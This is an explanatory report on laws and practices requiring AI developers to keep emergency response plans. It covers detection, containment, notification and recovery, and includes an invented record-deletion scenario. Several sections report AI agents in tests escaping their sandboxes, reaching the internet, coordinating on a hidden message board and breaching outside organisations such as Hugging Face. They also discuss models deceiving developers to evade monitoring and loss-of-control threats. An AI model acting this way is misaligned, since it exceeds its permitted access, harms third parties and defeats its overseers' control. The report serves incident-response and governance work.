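# Legal Duties on AI Developers to Maintain Emergency Response Protocols

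## What an emergency response protocol is and what a law can require of it

An emergency response protocol is an AI developer's written plan for what it will do when one of its systems causes serious harm, or is about to. The plan covers detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from the event. The law has long required operators of nuclear plants and chemical sites to keep similar plans. AI companies began publishing safety commitments voluntarily in 2023, and lawmakers in a few jurisdictions have since made parts of that practice mandatory.

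If a law requires only a written response plan, a company can comply even if nobody could carry out the plan in an emergency. The plan may name an officer who has left, or call for a shutdown that nobody on shift has the access rights to perform.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of a response plan in use. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send its model each hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, and their use spreads quickly. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that other agents are searching for trade secrets about US computer chips. The company's security team sees the press reports and alerts the chief information security officer. Following an existing playbook for the situation, the team restores the old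 limit for everyone except customers it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services, and informs the other customers and the relevant agencies. Some months later, once the culprits have been identified and tighter tracking is in place, it raises the limit again.

The response goes well because the company had already given someone the authority to act, listed the exempt customers, and made sure staff could switch the limit back on. It also works only because the company still controls access to the model. O'Brien and his co-authors excluded models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot withdraw them.

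### Incidents and frontier developers

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or creates an immediate risk of it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. California's legislature drew a narrower class, the critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, contains the four kinds:

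- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, where it causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

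Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so a developer that waited for a critical safety incident before using its plan would usually act too late.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The phrase appears in California's statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warned that policymakers had no shared, usable understanding of it. This makes emergency plans harder to draft. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an event should trigger an emergency response.

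A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers identify these models by the computing power used to train them, because a company can apply that test to itself before training begins. California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue when combined with their affiliates, must have a safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The legislature seems to have known that computing power is a rough proxy for danger, since the statute directs the state's Department of Technology to reassess these definitions every year.

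### The four phases of emergency management

Emergency managers divide their work into phases. *The Four Phases of Emergency Management* lists the American phases as mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. Flood insurance counts as mitigation and an evacuation plan as preparedness. China's revised Emergency Response Law, which China Daily (2024) reported would take effect that November, divides the work slightly differently. It puts prevention and preparedness together in the first phase and makes monitoring and early warning the second. Response and rescue come third, followed by recovery and reconstruction.

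The Chinese division suits AI better because it makes monitoring a separate phase. Misuse of a model is harder to notice than a flood, since it can look like ordinary customer traffic for weeks. O'Brien and his co-authors, who took their approach from cybersecurity, arrived at nearly the same four steps.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) applies the Chinese phases to AI developers. The table draws on its list and adds the document that would normally govern each kind of work.

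| Phase | What a developer does | Governing document |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Sets capability thresholds and matching safeguards; opens channels to the authorities | Safety framework for the thresholds, emergency plan for the channels |
| Monitoring and early warning | Tests models for dangerous capabilities; watches for suspicious queries | Both |
| Response and rescue | Fixes the fault, restricts or suspends access, reports the incident | Emergency plan |
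| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigates without assigning blame, revises its policies, rehearses past incidents | Emergency plan, with changes to the framework |

Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and measures that limit losses to fire escapes, and say they are more interested in prevention. Most of the field shares that preference. Gruetzemacher (2026) observed that there is extensive work on alignment and prevention, but very little on what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control.

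An emergency response protocol is mostly for use once an emergency has begun, but a company has to write it beforehand, in the first phase. The company then triggers the protocol in the second phase, carries it out in the third and corrects it in the fourth. An inspector who looks only at the first phase therefore learns little about whether anyone could act on the written protocol.

### The company's plan, the government's plan and the government's orders

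Writers on AI emergencies often use "preparedness" to mean a developer's own plan, a government's plan, or a government's power to give orders. These involve different actors, and a country can have any one of them without the others.

The early proposals mostly concerned governments. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how the US federal government would detect urgent national security threats from AI and what it could then do about them. They worked through three scenarios: a company loses control of an AI system it is using to automate its own research, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and a publicly released model helps someone make a biological weapon.

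To detect emergencies, they relied heavily on people inside the companies, recommending regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency, and resident inspectors like those used in nuclear safety. For the response, they recommended a dedicated government unit, written plans with triggers for activating them, and regular drills. In the loss-of-control scenario, they said the government should halt further development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. In the theft scenario, they conceded that little can be done once the weights are stolen, so nearly all the useful work is prevention.

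Little of this covers what a developer should put in its own plan. But the 48-hour programme depends on the company being able to stop a training run and lock down its weights at short notice, and the government's plan fails at its first step if the company has never worked out how to do so.

In September 2024 an international group of scientists extended the idea beyond one country. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan among those who met in Venice. Their text, in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), proposed agreements under which national AI safety authorities would commit to model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, meaning warning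 signs agreed in advance. The authorities would also coordinate a global contingency plan for severe incidents. These proposals were again addressed mainly to states.

Governments have since acted at different speeds. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that the US federal AI Action Plan was still a high-level blueprint that did not specify who would implement it or under what authority.

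An emergency order is a binding government instruction to restrict or shut down a model because of immediate danger. A plan alone doesn't give a government the authority to issue one, and without that authority it can only ask the company to cooperate. The policy institute Chatham House has recommended that governments prepare such powers before a crisis. Pre-defined triggers would activate the powers, officials could then demand data quickly and temporarily restrict operations, and courts and transparency rules would guard against misuse. Companies would also need to prepare, because otherwise a government could order a shutdown that nobody knows how to perform.

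### A ladder of possible duties

From weakest to strongest, a legislature can require a developer to have an emergency response plan, publish it, follow it, have it approved, and test it in front of outsiders, and can punish the developer if the plan fails.

A law that only requires a company to have a plan makes it decide in advance questions that are hard to settle mid-crisis, such as who may take a profitable model offline. China's 2025 guide for generative AI providers asks for roughly this much, though it is guidance rather than a statute. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, it calls on providers to prepare response strategies, detailed management plans and measures fitted to different types and grades of incident. If nobody outside the company has to read the plan, only a company that has written nothing will be found in breach of the duty.

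When a company publishes its protocol, customers, journalists and its own staff can compare the text with what the company does, and a regulator can pursue false statements about it. Publishing an emergency plan also carries an unusual risk, because attackers can read how the company detects attacks. California lets developers redact material for cybersecurity or public safety reasons, provided that they keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe and justify what they removed. Readers can complain about a weak plan, but they cannot make the company improve it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) asked whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk at all, and rated the statute "foundational but limited".

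A duty to follow the plan makes the plan legally enforceable. SB 53 combines this duty with the two below it. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. But the company decides what to commit to, and a commitment to convene the appropriate staff carries much less legal risk than a commitment to cut off access within an hour, so the duty can reward vagueness. The company can also change its commitments later. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped a commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate. California's provision on material changes requires a developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not to get anyone's permission.

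A law can also require approval, which means a regulator or expert panel reads the plan and can send it back. The Venice group suggested something similar for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For more dangerous models, it suggested, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. How much approval adds depends on what the approver knows. Somani and colleagues found no common framework for analysing the risk of loss of control, so an official might approve a plan for it because it is well written, without being able to judge whether it would work.

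In a tabletop discussion or live drill, an outside observer can see what reading the protocol can't show, such as whether the engineer on call is able to revoke access and how long it takes. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers train regularly on their escalation protocols. The observer should come from outside because a company that grades its own drill has an incentive to pass itself. Requirements for outside checks have proved politically fragile. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included third-party audits, a milder check than a witnessed drill, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version left them out.

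California and New York fine developers for breaching one of the lesser duties in their statutes, not for having a plan that fails. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum civil penalties as one million dollars in California and three million for repeat violations in New York. A developer that published a plan and followed it to the letter would not be in breach merely because the plan failed. If the law punished the failure itself, a well-written plan would no longer protect the company, which would have to find out for itself what works. But the punishment would come after the harm, and the harm may exceed anything the company can pay. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

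Rules can impose a stricter duty without imposing the weaker ones. A regulator can approve a confidential plan that the public never sees, and a court can punish a company for a disaster even if no law required it to have a plan. A stricter duty also doesn't guarantee a better plan, because a company can fully comply with a plan that commits it to nothing.

### From voluntary commitments to law, 2023 to 2026

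The move from company policy to statute took two years. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of the current type. Later that month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a general version for other companies. The core commitment was that if a model reaches a given dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place.

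*Deployment Corrections*, published at the end of the same month, recommended that developers set up dedicated teams and incident response plans for models already in use. It also noted that developers might hesitate to pull a model early because doing so could harm their reputation, reduce their revenue, expose them to a lawsuit or cause them to fall behind competitors.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set risk thresholds and define "explicit processes" for what they would do if a model crossed one. Zhang and colleagues count twenty signatories, eight of which failed to publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

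Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California legislature's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 aimed to implement the group's recommendations. Analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but objected that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

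The European Union had issued its code of practice that July. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legal requirements like these are still exceptions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary.

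In these laws, emergency response is a small part of a larger document that developers must write. SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address. The eighth is, in full, "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents."

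## What the plan has to contain, from detection to recovery

Those seven words let the company decide what the response plan contains, and companies have published little about what they would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored company documents against a list of criteria, gave Anthropic 50% for its incident procedures. Anthropic had written that it "will develop" procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving model weights, and for severe jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a deployed model past its safeguards. The reviewers gave credit for the pause and for restrictions on access, but found the rest generic, with no mention of sharing information with outsiders during an incident. Anthropic may well have a fuller internal version, since no company would publish details such as its engineers' phone numbers. But *AI Security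 Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, described current response practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

### The Chinese and American templates

The most detailed public template is the emergency response guide for generative AI services that TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, adopted in September 2025. It has ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases of response. The categories come from an existing standard for information security incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples, and Zhang and colleagues add model tampering. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) translates the phases as emergency preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling,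 and review and improvement.

Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* gives the fullest English account of the work in each phase. During preparation, providers set up and train an incident response team, hold drills, and build a knowledge base of risks and libraries of keywords. They then monitor the service and set up automatic alerts. In the third phase, emergency handling, they assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, make repairs, and restore and test the service. China's Emergency Response Law instead puts recovery in the fourth phase. Including it in the third makes sense for software, because a service can be running again within hours while the investigation takes weeks.

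The keyword libraries and the 2024 draft's case studies suggest that the committee was thinking mainly of chatbots and harmful content. In one case study, described in *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024), a system produced misleading medical information, and the response was to halt its spread and correct it. A provider can correct a wrong answer fairly easily, but it has much more trouble undoing what an agent has done inside a customer's systems.

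In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a template for handling incidents involving AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten voluntary practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It focuses on agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and thereby compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

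Together, the two templates suggest seven steps after preparation. A company can assign the decisions differently from the table, as long as a named person is responsible for each one.

| Step | Information needed | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic alerts, customer complaints, warnings from staff and outsiders | On-call engineer | An open incident, or a recorded reason for dismissing the alert |
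| Severity grading | Who is affected, how fast the harm is growing, whether the company can still stop it | Incident lead | A level, which the lead revises as facts arrive |
| Decision to act | The level, the available options and the cost of each | Incident lead or deputy, up to a set limit; an executive beyond it | An order to take a specific step |
| Containment | Where the model runs and what it has permission to do | Engineers with access rights; cloud providers for the copies they host | The harm stops spreading, and the logs survive |
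| Notification | Who is exposed and what they can do about it | Communications lead | Messages to customers, victims and authorities |
| Recovery | The cause, and evidence that the repair works | An executive who does not run the product | A return to service in stages |
| Review | Logs, a timeline and staff accounts | Reviewers from outside the response team | Changes to the plan, each with an owner and a date |

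### Detection

TC260 recommends automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This can work well against misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI has used continuous monitoring to detect and stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns, and that Anthropic's Clio system monitors use while preserving users' privacy. Monitoring an agent also needs to cover its actions, because the important evidence may be a command it ran rather than text it wrote. The US agencies recommend validating and securing the monitors themselves, since staff can't otherwise tell a failed monitor from one that has found nothing.

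Loss of control is harder to detect. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, noted that detection depends on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. They wanted governments and developers to agree on detection criteria, and governments to set up disclosure channels for developers' employees. More than a year later, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control still had not kept pace with the models.

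Even when the monitors work, a warning may not reach the people who need it. A plan can reduce this risk by requiring one shared log, where anyone who opens a new incident also sees earlier alerts about the same system, including dismissed ones.

### Severity grading

The Chinese draft had four levels, numbered from the most serious down: particularly severe, severe, moderate and general. According to Digital Policy Alert, a provider would grade an incident by its effect on operations and data, the business losses and the social harm. The final guide calls for immediate reporting at Level 3 and above. If it numbers its levels the same way as the draft, only incidents at the lowest level can wait for routine reporting.

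These criteria mostly measure damage already done, which suits a data leak better than a loss of control. An agent that has just gained unauthorized access to a system may not have harmed anyone yet. In Apollo Research's playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) graded loss of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They reviewed 130 works, plotted the 12 concrete scenarios they found, and divided the range into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

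This scale is too coarse for a company's night shift, because almost everything an engineer will ever see is a deviation. Persistence is still worth grading. The top level in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is reached when corrective measures no longer work, and a developer that waited until then to use its plan would have few options left.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades incidents by the response they justify. Class 0 calls for measures within a single data centre, and the developer may be able to stop the incident without outside help. Class 1 calls for restrictions on infrastructure such as cloud regions or networks. Class 2 calls for widespread emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, which is a matter for governments. Gruetzemacher concedes that the boundaries between classes are unclear, but this is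 probably the most useful of these schemes to a developer, because the grade shows whether the company needs to contact anyone outside it. A developer could combine it with the Chinese criteria by grading an incident on both and using the more serious result.

First estimates of an incident's severity are often too low. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more outside organisations affected than it first said. To allow for this, a plan can require the incident lead to choose the higher severity grade when facts are missing and to grade again at fixed intervals. This can also lead to false alarms. Stix and colleagues worry about false alarms over events that fall short of loss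 of control, and staff who are woken unnecessarily every week will start to ignore calls.

### The decision to act

On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the company's own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Detection and the first part of the investigation had worked. It is hard to know whether a written rule would have changed the decision, but a rule to stop the evaluation whenever agents did something of this kind would have required staff to justify continuing.

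A company has to settle several such questions before an emergency, starting with its thresholds for acting. Somani and colleagues found no agreed thresholds for loss of control, so each developer has to write its own, in terms a tired engineer can apply. A threshold should describe a specific event, such as "an agent has reached a system outside the test environment", because "the risk has become unacceptable" leaves the engineer to decide what is unacceptable. Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. Weak evidence could then justify a five-minute pause, while shutting down a service that hospitals use would require much stronger evidence.

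Some steps in the plan can be automatic. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as several AI systems setting one another off, from cases where a system works against its operators. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Inside a company, these could limit how fast agents act or make them wait for a person at certain points. For an adversarial system he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until someone has verified that the system is contained. Responders may not know in the first hour which kind of case they have, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he has not addressed how to tell. The cautious course is to let the automatic cut-off work and not reset it until the cause is clear.

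The plan also needs to name the people who can give orders. If it lists only job titles, someone responding at three in the morning has to look up who holds each job. Every post that can give an order should have at least two deputies, and the plan should set how long the engineer waits before trying the next person.

Authority to take a profitable model offline is probably the hardest point to agree on. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September 2026 and, two days later, said it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It made those decisions under intense public scrutiny, after months of disclosures. An incident lead at night has none of that support and may fear for their job. The plan could let the lead suspend a model for a limited time, say 24 hours, after which an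 executive must either extend the suspension or sign an order ending it. Preparing partial measures also helps, because staff will agree to them sooner than to a full shutdown. In February 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people and left the rest of the product running.

Finally, the company needs an emergency number at each cloud provider, a technical contact at each critical customer, and outside experts it has already vetted. Chatham House, writing about states and international bodies, argued that improvising a response entirely would probably take too long in an AI crisis. A developer that has only the number of its cloud provider's sales team would face much the same problem.

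### Containment

To contain an incident, responders need to know where the model is running and what it can do there. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers examine each system's deployment context (how and where it is used), its affordances (the tools and resources it can use) and its permissions. They meant this to prevent incidents by limiting each system to the permissions its task requires. A company that records this information and keeps it up to date can also use it in an emergency, since engineers can revoke any permission listed.

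Containment measures range from slowing a model down, to removing one tool or blocking one account, to restoring an earlier version or taking the model offline. *AI Security Priorities* proposes tools that would isolate machines automatically or return a model to a checkpoint known to be safe. Somani and colleagues consider defences such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices, so they ask developers for fast, flexible measures.

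Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit-breaker should fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if the mechanism itself breaks. Disconnection protects the public from the model but doesn't protect the customers who depend on it, so the plan should list critical customers.

Responders in a hurry can also destroy evidence. Restarting a machine may erase the record of what an agent did, and without that record the company can't tell victims what they lost. The US agencies put collecting and retaining evidence in the same stage as shutting down the unwanted activity. If saving the logs takes two minutes, the plan should put that step first.

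Responders may need their own AI models to read those logs. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish its staff from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware and reconstructed about 17,600 logged events. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. Other companies could arrange such access in advance.

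### Copies that the developer does not control

Z.ai could not have seen or stopped Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2, which was benign. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot revoke access, watch for misuse, remove a permission or force users to install a repaired version. Somani and colleagues note that people can also modify such models with little oversight. The developer can still stop distributing the files, publish a warning, release a corrected version and help those who run copies to find the problem, but each of these depends on someone else choosing to act.

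In early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in China. Zhang and colleagues describe how regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, while an industry alliance advised organisations to set up their own monitoring and to shut down and trace any problem they found. This left users responsible for the emergency response. A developer that intends to publish its weights has to decide beforehand whether it can accept an emergency plan with no containment step.

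Copies hosted by a cloud provider are easier to deal with because the provider can still suspend the hardware they run on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could also monitor their data centres for signs that a model is replicating without authorisation. But the developer needs a contract that obliges the provider to act on an emergency request, and both sides need a way to confirm that the request is genuine.

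### Notification

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and said the intruder was an autonomous agent. OpenAI did not publicly name its models as the source until July 21. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI told Hugging Face who was responsible ten days after the break-in.

People who can still prevent harm most need the first message. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues) found that, in crisis simulations run by RAND, specific and practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. It also found that governments relied on whatever the developer chose to share. The US agencies list affected parties first, then government, then the public. A company may have to contact affected parties and government almost together, because some laws set deadlines and, according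 to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House now expects immediate disclosure.

Companies often send notifications late because they want to know the cause first. A prepared template can help avoid this delay. The first message needs to cover only what the company has seen, what the recipient should do now and when the next update will come.

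### Recovery and review

Gruetzemacher adds a step between containment and recovery that he calls threat neutralisation. He argues that a company that lifts its restrictions before removing the cause returns to the conditions that produced the incident. He recommends restarting systems in a safe mode for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The US agencies similarly want developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, and the Chinese guide includes testing the service. A manager whose revenue depends on the restart should not be the person who approves it.

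Victims also have to recover, and this may take them longer than it takes the developer. Hugging Face, for example, closed the two routes the agent had used to run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. A developer's plan should include helping victims with this work, at least by giving them complete logs.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reviewing the incident in a blameless postmortem, which looks for failures without punishing the people involved, so that those closest to the incident will speak more openly. An internal review can miss what the whole company takes for granted. OpenAI (2026) had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models had done, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research assess the models' behaviour, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee. One result, listed in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident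 Technical Report*, was a commitment to centralise and strengthen its incident response process. Such findings are easy to shelve once the service is running again, so each needs an owner and a deadline, and the next exercise should include it.

### An invented incident, with and without a plan

Suppose a developer sells an agent that tidies business records. The developer runs it on its own service, two cloud providers host copies, and one large customer runs a copy on its own machines. On Friday evening the developer releases an update. At 2:00 on Saturday morning, updated agents start deleting live records they have mistaken for duplicates.

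With a usable plan, the night goes roughly like this:

- 2:10: An alert shows deletions at five times the usual rate across forty customer accounts. The on-call engineer checks the list of critical customers and finds two hospital booking systems among the forty. Under the grading rule this is a level 2 incident, so she has to wake the incident lead.
- 2:25: The lead has not answered for ten minutes. She calls the first deputy.
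- 2:40: The deputy orders her to save the logs and remove the agents' permission to change or delete records. He may do this for up to 24 hours without asking an executive.
- 2:50: Deletions stop on the developer's own service. The agents can still read records and answer questions, so most customers can keep working.
- 3:00: The deputy rings the cloud providers' emergency lines. One removes the permission within twenty minutes and the other takes until 4:10. A colleague phones the hospitals, then the customer with its own copy, whose night operator switches the agent off at 3:45.
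- 5:00: Each affected customer receives a list of the records its agents deleted and advice on protecting its backups. The developer informs the authorities and says that it does not yet know the cause.
- 8:00: Engineers trace the deletions to the update. They restore the previous version for five customers who have agreed to test it, without permission to change anything.
- 12:00: The lead, now awake, grades the incident again. The logs show 52 affected accounts rather than forty, but the level stays the same.
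- Monday: An executive from outside the product team approves the return of full permissions in stages. The review starts the next day.

Without a plan, the engineer sees the same alert at 2:10, guesses that a large customer is clearing out old data, and goes back to other work. At 7:30 a hospital reports that its Saturday appointments have disappeared. The support desk opens a ticket because it has no weekend number for engineering. By 9:30 three more complaints have arrived, and the engineer connects them with the alert. She does not have the rights to change the agents' permissions, and the colleague who does is on a flight.

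Eleven people join a call at 11:00. The head of sales warns that a suspension would breach several contracts, and someone asks whether the update is really to blame. At 12:30 they reach the chief executive, who orders the whole service offline. Deletions stop there at 12:50, after ten hours and fifty minutes instead of fifty minutes. If the agents worked at a steady rate, they have deleted thirteen times as many records.

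The shutdown also cuts off customers whose agents were working properly, and restarting the machines wipes part of the logs, so the company cannot tell some customers what they lost. The only contact the engineer can find for the cloud providers is an account manager's voicemail, and the hosted copies keep deleting records until Monday morning. The customer with its own copy learns of the problem from a news site on Sunday.

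A company whose plan existed only on paper would do somewhat better, because the engineer would still reach the deputy by 2:40. But if nobody had built a way to remove a single permission, or given her the rights to use it, the deputy would have to choose between shutting down the whole service and letting the deletions continue while they looked for someone who could help.

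## Arguments for and against making the plan compulsory

A developer already has reason to keep a working plan, because a night like the one when the records were deleted would lose it customers. Supporters of a legal duty have to show that this incentive is too weak, or that the public needs something from the plan that the company doesn't. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had to use an invented case to illustrate the need for contingency plans, but there have been real cases since the summer of 2026.

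### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an account of the July breach. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it. On July 4 the agents' activity disabled an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and restarted its tests. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand that agents were cooperating. On July 11 the agents broke into Hugging Face.

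Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in, and concerned its internal systems, which the agents had also entered. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and notified Hugging Face by July 21. Axios reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

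OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some training of models it intended to release. It also tightened its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI could stop research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

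The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its past tests, where it found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic began disclosing these incidents on July 30, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. By September 9 it had disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. It judged that the models had acted recklessly but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta also investigated and found that its models had entered outside systems.

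The longest known delay in a government learning of an incident was in Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal there in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether any law required these events to be reported earlier depends on how each statute defines an incident.

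The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, responded much faster to an incident of its own. It noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour, according to *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off*, by the newsletter writer ajsai. Investigators found no resulting harm.

### Five arguments for a duty

The case for making the plan compulsory draws on five arguments, which have different premises and support somewhat different duties.

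| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | A slow response adds to the harm. Most of the added harm falls on people outside the company. A company pays only for preparation that saves it money. | Without a duty, companies prepare less than the public needs. |
| Response time | Harm grows while an incident continues. Access rights, contacts and trained staff take weeks to arrange. | The law has to require preparation in advance, because a penalty afterwards cannot restore the lost hours. |
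| Competition | Preparation costs money and can delay releases. A company that prepares alone bears costs that its rivals avoid. | A rule for all of them removes the disadvantage. |
| Early signs | The first signs of trouble appear in a developer's own tests and logs. Nobody else can see them. | The duty to watch for them and act has to fall on the developer. |
| A known counterpart | In an emergency, officials need facts and someone who can carry out a request. They cannot quickly find that person in a company they do not know. | Each developer has to name a contact in advance and explain what the company is able to do. |

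### Harm to outsiders

As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer faces a one-in-ten chance each year of an incident that does $5 million of damage for every hour it lasts. The developer bears 10% of the damage and other people bear the rest. It could cut its response time from ten hours to two by spending $2 million a year on staff, controls and drills.

| | Developer | Society, including the developer |
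|---|---|---|
| Damage avoided per hour | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Damage avoided by responding eight hours sooner | $4 million | $40 million |
| Expected saving per year, at a one-in-ten chance | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Yearly cost of preparing | $2 million | $2 million |
| Net result | Loss of $1.6 million | Gain of $2 million |

A developer that considered only its own finances would not prepare for an incident, even though society would gain if it did. It would prepare voluntarily only if it bore at least half the damage. The case for a duty also depends on how likely an incident is, because if the chance were below one in twenty a year, preparing would cost more than it saved everyone combined. A duty merely to have a plan would not ensure preparation, because the developer could pay a consultant $50,000 for a document that saves no time in responding to an incident.

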